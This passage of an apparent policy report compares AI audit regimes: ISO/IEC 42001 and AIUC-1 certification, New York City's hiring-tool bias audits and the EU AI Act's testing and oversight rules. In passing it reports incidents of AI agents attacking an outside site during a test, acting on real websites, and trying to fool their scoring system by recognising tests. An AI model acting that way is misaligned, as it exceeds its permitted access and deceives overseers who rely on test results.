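CEPA lists Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as certificate holders, and notes that large technology companies such as AWS, Google and Microsoft have certified "parts of their AI operations". AWS's first certificate, announced in November 2024, covered four services: Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models, and tools for answering business questions, reading documents and transcribing speech. Microsoft's announcement the following year concerned Microsoft 365 Copilot, its office assistant, and IBM's concerned its Granite family of models.

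A certificate's scope can change, so the current certificate is a better guide than an old announcement. For AI experiments, it matters whether the scope includes research and testing or only the products that customers buy. A company can truthfully advertise its certificate in either case, but the certifier's rules forbid it to imply that the certificate covers activities outside the scope.

### Guidance without a certificate

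The US government took a different approach with the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST released in January 2023. The AI Journal's *Global AI Governance* describes its four functions. "Govern" covers policies and a culture of attention to risk. "Map" means understanding the risks and benefits of a particular system. "Measure" means testing and monitoring the system, and "manage" means devoting enough resources to the risks identified.

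Much of this overlaps with ISO/IEC 42001, and NIST has published a guide that matches the two. But the framework is guidance, with no formal certification scheme. A company can say it follows the framework, and a sceptical customer has no official list of requirements to check that claim against. Still, a small organisation can use the framework without paying for an audit, and can ignore the parts that don't fit.

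Guidance can still gain legal weight if a law refers to it. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, required organisations that use high-risk AI systems to run a risk programme that is reasonable in light of the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. Someone would then have to judge whether each programme is reasonable. The European Union is developing separate standards for its own AI Act, so an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not establish compliance there.

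### Good processes and unsafe experiments

A certificate shows that a company has a process for managing AI and, as far as the auditors' samples show, follows it. It shows little about whether a particular model or experiment is safe. CEPA points out that certification does not guarantee that ChatGPT gives accurate answers or that nobody can misuse Claude. Certifiers must also state on every certificate that it does not authorise the company to label its products, processes or services as certified.

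Anthropic has held a certificate since January 2025, but its models took unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use in 2026. This does not prove that the certifier made a mistake, because the certificate's scope may not have covered those activities, and a company can meet the standard and still have accidents if it handles them properly. After the incidents, Anthropic searched for similar configuration errors, which is the kind of response the improvement clause requires. But customers would have been wrong to take the certificate as a promise about how Claude would behave.

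The controls also barely cover dangerous testing. None specifically requires a developer to keep an AI system contained while testing it. The control on event logs lets the organisation decide when to keep them, with a minimum of "when the AI system is in use". A developer could argue that this excludes tests before release, which is when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Another control covers telling users about incidents, but Hugging Face was a bystander rather than a user. A careful developer would add its own controls for all of this, which the standard allows.

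Defenders of process audits can reply that auditors have no better evidence to collect at this scale. A large developer may run thousands of tests a year on models that it replaces every few months, and no test proves a model safe in every situation. A small team of auditors can examine the procedure that governs all those tests and check a sample within a few weeks. Process requirements also last longer than technical ones. A requirement to reassess risks after a significant change would have applied to AutoGPT as soon as it appeared, even though no existing test of the underlying model covered it. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, an AI video company, similarly argues in CEPA's article that it is hard for rigid laws to keep pace with AI, while standards gave his company a structure for managing its risks.

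The OpenAI incident supports this reply, because much of what went wrong was procedural. Warnings did not reach the people who needed them, and staff let a run continue after an alarm. An auditor could have found these problems by tracing a few alarms from the first alert to the final decision, without understanding how the models worked.

So the focus on process seems defensible. The larger weakness is that the company writes so many of the criteria itself. One developer might accept a one-in-a-hundred chance that a test will reach an outside system, while another accepts only one in a million, and both could hold the same certificate. British regulators of animal experiments avoid this by approving a severity limit for each project before it starts. AI developers could at least publish their risk criteria and statements of applicability, so that outsiders could see what the auditors had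 checked. ISO/IEC 42001 only requires organisations to make their AI policy and necessary controls available to interested parties "as appropriate".

### AIUC-1 and repeated tests

AIUC-1 is an attempt to add tests of an AI system's behaviour to audits of this kind. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) developed it for AI agents that businesses use or sell. It covers six areas, including security, safety and data privacy. CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026) reports that certification involves thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents, and that testers examine an agent's behaviour at least quarterly. AIUC also updates the standard every quarter, according to Sensiba. An annual ISO surveillance audit could miss several versions of an agent that these tests would examine.

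In October 2026, AIUC and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) joined to offer a service that combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2 (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). In a SOC 2 examination, licensed independent accountants assess an organisation's controls over its information systems against criteria that the AICPA publishes. The organisation receives a report with the accountant's opinion, not a certificate. Sigman notes that SOC 2 has no requirements specific to AI. The AICPA has opened a consultation on revising the criteria (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*).

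The combination makes sense because the two parts produce different evidence. An accountant can establish who can change an agent's permissions and whether anyone reviews those changes, while a tester can find out whether a stranger could trick the agent into revealing confidential data.

Early certificates are narrow, however. CFO Dive reports that the accounting firm KPMG obtained one for a single internal voice agent, which interviews the firm's professionals to collect their expertise. Aisha Tahirkheli of KPMG called the certificate "evidence of rigor" but said it did not eliminate risk. Other holders that KPMG names, such as Harvey (legal AI) and Cursor (programming tools), mainly sell AI products to businesses.

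AIUC-1 also has fewer layers of oversight than ISO/IEC 42001, because AIUC both writes the standard and accredits the auditors, with no separate accreditation body above it. arc42's *AIUC-1* cautions that the standard is a commercial initiative by one small company. AIUC also offers insurance for AI agents, which gives it a financial reason to want tests that predict failures, but also to want many customers.

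More frequent tests would not solve the problem that METR and Redwood found at OpenAI, where agents tried to fool the system that scored them. A good result is weak evidence if the agent can recognise the test and behave differently afterwards. Certification also covers only the chosen scope. Like an ISO certificate, an AIUC-1 certificate for a developer's customer-service agent would provide no evidence about a hacking test on an unreleased model at the same company.

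## A required audit with weak enforcement: New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers who use certain AI tools to choose staff to obtain an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The city's rules fix what the auditor has to calculate. ISO/IEC 42001 certification, by contrast, is voluntary, and companies set most of their own thresholds. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes the city as the first jurisdiction in the world to require such audits of commercial systems. The law covers ordinary hiring, not experiments, but its record is useful to anyone drafting audit requirements for frontier developers.

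### Who needs an audit

The law covers "automated employment decision tools". These are programs that use machine learning or similar techniques to score, rank or classify people, and that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's judgement about whom to hire or promote. It applies to jobs based at least part-time in a New York City office, and to remote jobs attached to one. Screening counts as an employment decision, but searching a database for people to invite to apply does not, because those people have not applied.

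The city defines "substantially assist or replace" narrowly. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, lists three cases: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. An employer therefore needs an audit if it gives the software's score 60 percent of the weight and an interview 40 percent, but not if it uses the same software with the weights reversed, and nobody checks the weights beforehand. Fisher Phillips, another law firm, writes that employers can properly treat themselves as outside the law as long as human managers play the predominant role.

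The employer, not the tool's vendor, is responsible for the audit, although a vendor may commission one for its customers to use. The auditor must not work for either company, have a significant financial interest in either, or have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the enforcing agency's guide for employers, explains that the city does not approve auditors. The law therefore has no equivalent of the accreditation used to check ISO certifiers.

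Employers must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using a tool, and tell them which qualifications or characteristics it will assess. An applicant may ask for a different process, but the employer does not have to provide one unless another law requires it.

The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation lasting a year could cost at most $547,500. Wright and colleagues point out that the law does not specify whether violations are counted per tool, per applicant or per job advertisement, which makes the total cost hard to predict.

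### Calculating an impact ratio

The auditor's main task is to divide one group's selection rate by another's. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women.

| | Applicants | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 50 | 50 ÷ 100 = 0.5 | 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1 |
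| Women | 100 | 40 | 40 ÷ 100 = 0.4 | 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 |

The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Auditors calculate it by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. If a tool produces scores instead of a yes or no, they replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median of all applicants.

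The women's ratio of 0.8 means that women advanced at four-fifths of the men's rate. This is exactly the threshold in the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has used to decide when a difference in selection rates deserves a closer look. The ratio does not show who eventually got the job or why the rates differed. The men may have had more relevant experience, the tool may have marked women down for career breaks, or the gap may be due to chance, which is quite possible with only 200 applicants.

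The median can hide a much larger gap. Suppose that 50 of the 100 men and 50 of the 100 women score above it, giving a perfect ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers, and eight of them are men, the ratio of women's to men's interview rates is 0.02 ÷ 0.08, or 0.25. Gerchick and colleagues criticise the use of the median because employers set their own cut-off scores.

Missing data also make the ratios uncertain. Suppose another 25 people applied for the job in the table without stating their sex. If all of them were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40 ÷ 125, or 0.32, and their ratio would fall to 0.64. If the tool advanced them all, the women's rate would be 65 ÷ 125, or 0.52. Women would then be the most selected group, with a ratio of 1, and the men's ratio would be 0.5 ÷ 0.52, or about 0.96. Gerchick and colleagues calculated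 the lowest possible ratios for the published audits that gave the necessary figures. Under this worst-case assumption about the missing applicants, 70 percent of the ratios were below 0.8. When they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, 28 percent were.

#### No pass mark

The law requires employers to publish the ratio but does not set a minimum. An employer can comply by publishing a ratio of 0.3, but violates the law if it publishes nothing, even if its tool scores 0.95. According to the city's guide, the law requires no specific action after a bad result, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply.

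This gives employers a reason not to publish their ratios. A low published ratio could help a rejected applicant or the EEOC build a discrimination case, and Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may consider a city fine the smaller risk. The federal legal risk may be shrinking. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the commission is close to withdrawing its decades-old guidelines on avoiding unintended discrimination in hiring.

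### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues trained 155 Cornell University students to look for audits and notices as a determined job seeker would. The students spent up to half an hour on each employer, searching its website and its profiles on two job sites. The researchers drew the 391 employers at random from a list made up mostly of companies that had hired Cornell graduates or offered well-known internships, so the sample leans towards professional jobs.

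They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The students may have missed some documents, since employers posted them in places as different as website footers and FAQs. The researchers therefore also wrote to the employers, and obtained two of the 18 audits that way.

The study does not establish how many of the about 95 percent of employers without a posted audit were breaking the law. Such an employer might use no hiring tool of this kind, or might use one and give it too little weight to be covered. It might have sent its notices by email. It might also never have heard of the law, still be looking for an auditor, or be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider cannot tell whether a missing document is a violation. Of the 26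 employers that answered their letters, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

Some evidence suggests that some employers hid bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the posted audits were below 0.8, but auditors in a companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market fell below that line. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with two low ratios before the students began their search. None of this is proof, and the number of audits may be low partly because few employers let software outweigh every other factor.

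### One problem or seventeen

The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local government, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. In December 2025, the Comptroller's auditors reported that this enforcement was "ineffective". Timko and Schmidt give a detailed account in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which carries out bias audits and would probably gain customers from stricter enforcement.

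The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. DLA Piper adds that the department had neither followed its own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office.

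How the department chose the companies may matter more than what it missed. It took them from Cornell and American Civil Liberties Union lists of employers with published audits, so the review could not have included a company that had ignored the law completely.

For everyone else, the department relied mainly on complaints, and it received very few. State auditors tested the complaint process by calling 311, the city's information line, about hiring tools. Three quarters of their calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. Timko and Schmidt report that the department also kept incomplete records of complaints and how it resolved them.

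A working telephone line would not have solved the problem, because the department asks people who complain to name the tool and its type. An applicant would normally learn this from the employer's notice, which an employer that ignores the law is unlikely to send. Hugging Face could find evidence of OpenAI's intrusion in its own server records, but a rejected applicant has no evidence beyond the rejection itself.

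Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, while the Comptroller found that the department could act without a complaint but rarely did. The review of 32 companies suggests the Comptroller was at least partly right, since reading published audits requires neither a complaint nor special powers.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources for a broader approach. But if outsiders cannot tell which employers the law covers, there would be little evidence of violations even if they were common. The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints, closer reviews of audits, and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without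 them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the state auditors had found.

The law's publishing duty does quite well on the four tests of auditability. It names the employer as the responsible party, requires an observable act by a fixed date, and produces a public record. But an inspector can apply those tests only after establishing that the law covers the employer. In New York, employers decided for themselves whether they were covered, and the regulator waited for complaints from people who could not know about those decisions, so the law's precise calculation and daily fine achieved little.

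### More staff in 2026

The department has had a more aggressive leader since early 2026, when Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, became commissioner. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients that November, reports that the department has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. It also lists algorithmic decisions among Levine's early priorities. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* describes an AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

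WilmerHale notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas. If Levine used that power to ask employers how much weight they give a tool's score, he could test their claims to be exempt, which no researcher or applicant can do. Without such subpoenas, more staff would only mean more careful reading of the audits that employers choose to publish. Fisher Phillips describes state bills that would go further by covering tools that play a lesser part in decisions and letting applicants sue both employers and vendors.

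### What the audits were good for

Wright and colleagues criticise the law severely, but they credit it with some initial progress. It created a market for auditors and made some employers measure their tools and discuss whether they needed them. One company told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City but still used them elsewhere.

Auditors also learned from the work. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe how their firm, Eticas.ai, collected audits made under the law, identified good practices and built software to automate the required tests. They sell this kind of service, so they have a reason to value it, but they also discuss the law's limitations and offer their experience to other cities and states.

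Because the bias audits were public, Gerchick and colleagues could collect and check 116 of them from 2023 and 2024, which they could not have done with confidential ISO certification reports. In 54 percent they found at least one impact ratio above 1. The city's definition rules this out, because it divides by the highest rate, but auditors had disagreed about which groups to include in the comparison. Some had tested tools on invented data, in one case with scores from a random number generator. Others had pooled data from several employers, so readers could not tell how a tool performed at the company that posted the audit. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, attribute some of these problems to the city's rules, which leave auditors to decide how to gain access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

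The next legislature can avoid these mistakes, for instance by requiring employers to file each audit in a public register before they use the tool, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. Whether the law has made hiring fairer is still unknown. An employer who abandons a biased tool may go back to human reviewers who are more biased, and no law requires anyone to publish an impact ratio for those reviewers.

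## From ethics guidelines to law in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act also regulates hiring software, as one of many uses of AI it classes as "high-risk". Several of the Act's requirements for these uses began as ethical guidelines and became legal rules backed by fines.

In June 2018 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws and enforces some of them, set up an independent High-Level Expert Group on AI. The group had to write ethics guidelines and recommendations on policy and investment (Smuha, 2019, *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*). It published a draft of the guidelines in December 2018 and the final Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI on 8 April 2019. The guidelines were voluntary and contained seven requirements: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency,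 fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. The Commission reports in its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2019)168* (2019) that the people it consulted welcomed the guidelines' "practical nature".

### Human oversight from principle to standard

Under the guideline on oversight, quoted in PANELFIT's *Human agency and oversight*, "AI systems should support human autonomy and decision-making" and allow for human oversight. The group described three forms of oversight. A person can approve every decision, monitor the system and step in when necessary, or decide whether and when to use it. The group did not specify which form suits which system, but it said that weaker oversight calls for more testing and stricter governance.

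The guidelines included a trial version of a self-assessment list, and the group published the final version in July 2020. One question in the trial list is whether the developer considered how to divide tasks between the system and people. Almost any developer can answer yes, because the list doesn't specify how much consideration is enough. Another question is whether the system has a stop button or some other way to abort an operation safely. An outsider could test that, but developers did not have to show their answers to anyone. *Considerations in assessing trustworthy AI* reproduces the trial list's warning that completing it "is not evidence of legal compliance".

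Article 14 of the AI Act made the stop button a legal requirement. The current text is in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an edition marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke. Providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems or sell them under their own name, must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it in a safe state. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

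An auditor can easily check a system's stop button, but Article 14's other requirements have no clear threshold because they apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". If a recruiter accepts 98 percent of a hiring tool's rankings, the tool may be very good, or the recruiter may have stopped thinking about the rankings. Article 14 provides no test for distinguishing between these two cases.

Legislators were more exact about remote biometric identification, such as identifying a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule passes all four tests of auditability if the users record each confirmation. But national or EU law can waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could do some of the worst damage.

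Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing thresholds, but Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists the one on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, as under development. The same list includes a published standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists.

A finished standard could require the following (the figures are invented): "The provider shall test the hiring tool with at least 20 trained recruiters. The provider shall plant 50 clearly wrong rankings among 500, and the recruiters shall correct at least 40 of them." An auditor could check compliance without forming an opinion about automation bias.

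| Stage | Rule on stopping or overseeing the system | Consequence of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines, 2019 | The system should allow for human oversight | None |
| Self-assessment list, 2020 | Is there a stop button or a safe way to abort? | None |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Overseers must be able to halt the system in a safe state | A fine, once the duty applies |
| Technical standard | Still a draft | The provider must prove compliance in another way |

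### Who checks a high-risk system

The standards that matter most for the Act are "harmonised" ones. The European Commission requests them from European standards organisations, checks the result and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes them as translating legal requirements into technical specifications. CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, handle most of the work on AI. They set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021.

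A system that conforms to a harmonised standard has a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Providers may choose not to follow the standard, but then they must document how else they comply.

For most high-risk uses, including hiring, education and credit scoring, the provider assesses its own system, and no outside body has to examine it before it goes on sale. The provider prepares technical documentation, sets up a quality management system, signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the product and, in most cases, registers it in an EU database. The Commission can extend outside assessment to these uses if self-assessment works badly.

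Providers of biometric systems, by contrast, may choose self-assessment only if they have applied harmonised standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, in full. Otherwise, the system must be assessed by a notified body, a certifier designated by a national authority. The notified body has to suspend or withdraw its certificate if the system stops meeting the requirements and the provider does not correct this in time. Allowing self-assessment makes sense as a reward for following a standard, but it also means that fewer biometric systems will need outside inspection once the standards are finished. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the assessment that already exists for the product.

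Market surveillance authorities, the regulators that check products on sale, can demand the provider's documentation for ten years. They can also ask for the system's automatic logs, which the provider must keep for at least six months. A large company that breaks the rules for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Unlike the EU, New York City requires an independent audit of hiring tools. But the AI Act deals better with companies that decide the rules do not cover them. A provider may conclude that its system is exempt because it poses no significant risk, even though the use is on the high-risk list. It must then write down its reasons before selling the system, and register it. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amended the Act, shortened the registration form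 but kept the duty to register. Inspectors will therefore have a list of providers that exempted themselves, which New York's inspectors never had, but they will still have to find the providers that neither comply nor register.

### Unfinished standards and postponed duties

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard written to support the Act. The standard sets requirements for a provider's quality management system and, unlike ISO/IEC 42001, is aimed at legal compliance. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that EN 18286 became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, after the Commission published its reference.

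It is debatable how much protection EN 18286 gives a provider. Under Article 40, the presumption applies to the requirements for high-risk systems themselves, such as accuracy and human oversight, while the duty to run a quality management system is in a different part of the Act. The standards for the systems themselves are at an earlier stage. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and the logging part of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) went to national members for comment as drafts in May 2026.

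To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that some AI standards could skip the final formal vote if the earlier consultation had a positive result. According to *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the committee would then address consultation comments in the next version. CEN and CENELEC called the measure exceptional and temporary, but the committee could still leave a well-founded objection about discrimination until the next version while providers already rely on the current one.

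The delay is the main reason the Digital Omnibus gives for postponing the high-risk rules. National authorities were also late setting up their offices. Parliament approved the change on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. It took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The Act's first bans on harmful practices |
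| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including those on real-world tests, and fines for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for listed high-risk uses such as hiring (previously 2 August 2026) |
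| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products (previously 2 August 2027) |

Companies fairly complained that they would soon face fines for failing requirements that nobody had yet turned into tests. But the Act's requirements did not depend on standards, and providers could have shown compliance by other means. The postponement also sets an awkward precedent, because companies send experts to the committees that write the standards and have now seen that slow work can delay the law.

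Systems already on sale when the high-risk rules begin to apply are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If even one unit was lawfully sold before the rules begin to apply, later units of the same model are exempt too. AI products change often, so many will lose this exemption fairly soon, but until then their providers have a reason to avoid improvements that would count as significant.

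### Experiments outside the Act

The Act has two exemptions for research. One covers AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The other covers research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, but not tests "in real world conditions". Other EU laws, such as those on data protection, still apply to exempt work.

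A repeat of the Zurich experiment in an EU country would probably fall outside the Act's testing rules. Those rules apply only to high-risk systems, and a system that persuades strangers in an online debate is not listed as high-risk unless it is meant to influence elections or how people vote. The researchers could also argue that their system is exempt because they built it solely for scientific research. Whether they needed anyone's consent would then depend on data protection law, national law and their university's rules.

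OpenAI's hacking test shows a different gap. The Act exempts testing of unreleased models, except in real-world conditions. Future of Life Institute's *Article 60* reproduces the definition of a real-world test as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that it meets the Act's requirements. The attack on Hugging Face would probably not count, because OpenAI meant its test to stay in a closed environment. The exemption protects researchers from having to treat every prototype as a product, which is sensible for prototypes that stay in the laboratory but much less so for agents that can leave it.

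### Tests in real-world conditions

Where the testing rules apply, they are among the most auditable in the Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 141*, which reproduces one of the Act's explanatory notes, says the rules are meant to let providers develop high-risk systems faster, with guarantees for the people affected.

Suppose a company has an unreleased tool that ranks job applicants and wants to test it on real applicants in Spain. Articles 60 and 61 require the company to take these steps.

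1. The company writes a plan covering the test's aims, methods, location, duration and monitoring, and submits it to the Spanish market surveillance authority.
2. The authority approves the plan and the test. If it does not answer within 30 days, the company may treat both as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence.
3. The company registers the test and receives an identification number that is unique across the EU.
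4. Each applicant receives clear information about the test and gives consent freely before taking part. The company dates and documents the consent and gives the applicant a copy.
5. Qualified people oversee the test, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the tool's rankings.
6. The test ends within six months. The company can extend it once, for up to six more months, if it explains why to the authority beforehand.

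Applicants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and ask the company to delete their personal data. The company must report serious incidents, and if it cannot reduce the danger at once, it must suspend or end the test. Authorities can inspect without notice. These rules do not replace any ethics review that other laws require.

An auditor could compare the list of applicants with the signed consents, much as a research inspector would, but a signature would not show that an applicant consented freely. Someone who badly needs the job may suspect that refusing will count against them, despite any assurance on the form. The company could reduce this pressure by ensuring that the people who make hiring decisions never learn who refused.

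A weaker rule applies to police tests. If asking for consent would make a test impossible, the police can run it without consent, provided that the test and its outcome do not harm the people involved and their data are deleted afterwards.

Approval by silence is the weakest step, because an overworked European authority could let a test begin without reviewing it. In the United States, an overworked review board delays the research instead. The risk is practical, since the Omnibus cites delays in designating national authorities as a reason for postponing other duties.

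#### What the Omnibus changed

Article 60 originally covered only the listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and education. The Omnibus extended it to AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts, but left Article 61, on consent, unchanged.

A new Article 60a lets member states allow tests of AI in another group of products, including cars, aircraft and machinery. Consent, withdrawal and the time limits still apply, and the company and the authority must agree on a plan. But Article 60a omits the condition that the company can reverse the system's decisions, perhaps because nobody can undo a car's braking. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* gives 2 August 2026 as the date the extended testing rules began to apply.

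Under the new timetable, the rules on testing a hiring tool already apply, but the rules on selling one do not apply until December 2027. Until then, the AI Act requires a company to have a plan, approval and consent to test its tool on applicants before release, but not to put the unfinished tool on the market. Data protection and employment law still restrict what the company can do. Linnet Taylor's complaint about unfinished products fits this situation well.

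### The Code of Practice and the AI Office

The Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. They must document the models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model is capable enough to pose "systemic risk", its provider must also test it (including by attacking it to find weaknesses), reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

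There is no harmonised standard yet for meeting these duties. Independent experts instead wrote a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary. That summer OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The Code falls between a guideline and a harmonised standard. Signatories can cite it as evidence that they comply with the Act, while companies that refuse to sign have to show compliance in another way. But the European Parliament and Council state in the Omnibus that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. The Commission can therefore ask a signatory for more evidence without first rebutting a presumption that the signatory complies.

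Signing a code also has a financial benefit. The Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it must consider commitments made under a code when it sets the amount. Signing the White House accord brings no such benefit.

The Commission has been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office, which supervises the models, can request documents and evaluate a model, and a company that refuses access risks a fine. Unlike METR and Redwood, the AI Office would not depend on a company's goodwill for access, at least for models the company has placed on the EU market.

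The Omnibus gave the AI Office further powers over AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, with some exceptions, and over AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. Its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and ask staff to explain them. This would have helped them find out why OpenAI's staff let the June run continue, but they cannot enter an office in San Francisco. The AI Office can also bring in independent auditors and impose daily penalties until a company cooperates.

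Another new power lets the AI Office make commitments legally binding when a company under investigation offers them. A company might commit to adding a new control on its agents, for example. If it breaks a binding commitment, the AI Office can fine it and reopen the case. The Office must publish these decisions and any penalties, with the company's name, so outsiders can follow how often it uses its powers. The Omnibus also calls for enough permanent technical staff, although the EU budget will decide how many the Office gets. New York's experience suggests that staffing matters as much as the size of the fines.

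### Who should set the pass mark

Critics mainly object that private organisations are settling questions about people's rights. In the hypothetical oversight standard, recruiters had to correct 40 of 50 wrong rankings. Whoever chose that figure would have decided that ten applicants in the test could lose out to an uncaught error. Voters cannot remove the members of JTC 21, and companies can usually spare more experts for years of meetings than charities can.

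A complainant questioned the Commission about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts on JTC 21, then took these concerns to the European Ombudsman, who examines complaints about EU institutions. Access to the finished standards is another problem, because standards bodies usually sell them. In a 2024 case about toy-safety standards, the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

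Defenders reply that a law cannot contain the tests. Article 14 covers hiring tools, exam software and systems that control power supplies, and no single stopping time or error rate would suit them all. The Commission's Joint Research Centre says the role of standards is to define how to meet the Act's requirements in practice. Legislators would struggle to write hundreds of pages of test methods and update them whenever the technology changed. Even the Omnibus, which mostly moved deadlines and adjusted existing rules, took almost eight months from proposal to signature.

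The standards process also has some safeguards. Consumer groups can take part, and the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the start, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The Commission can refuse to publish a standard's reference. If standards "insufficiently address fundamental rights concerns" and no suitable standard is expected, the Commission can write its own common specifications, which give providers the same presumption of conformity.

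The defenders are right about test methods, but their argument is much weaker for pass marks. Engineers and psychologists know best how to plant wrong rankings in a trial and how many recruiters it needs, but they have no special authority to decide how many applicants may suffer from the remaining errors. Legislators can set such a threshold themselves when they think the stakes are high enough, as they did with the two-person rule for biometric matches.

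JTC 21 could therefore write the methods and let the Commission set the few thresholds that directly affect rights. The Commission would have to publish its reasons and consult the groups affected. This would take longer, and the Commission might give in to lobbying as easily as a committee would. But a rejected applicant would at least know which public body had chosen the threshold, and could ask a member of the European Parliament to challenge it.

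## State laws on frontier AI in California, New York and Illinois

California mostly lets AI companies decide what thresholds their systems must meet. SB 53, its main law on frontier AI, requires the largest developers to publish their own safety rules and lets the state sue them for breaking those rules. Europeans disagree about whether a standards committee or the European Commission should set the thresholds.

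Many of these companies had already promised to write such rules. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies voluntarily committed to publish safety frameworks, documents explaining how they assess severe risks and when they would hold a model back. No one could penalise a company that broke this promise. In SB 53, California's legislators acknowledged that the major developers had made frameworks "an industry best practice", but found that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

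### Who has to comply

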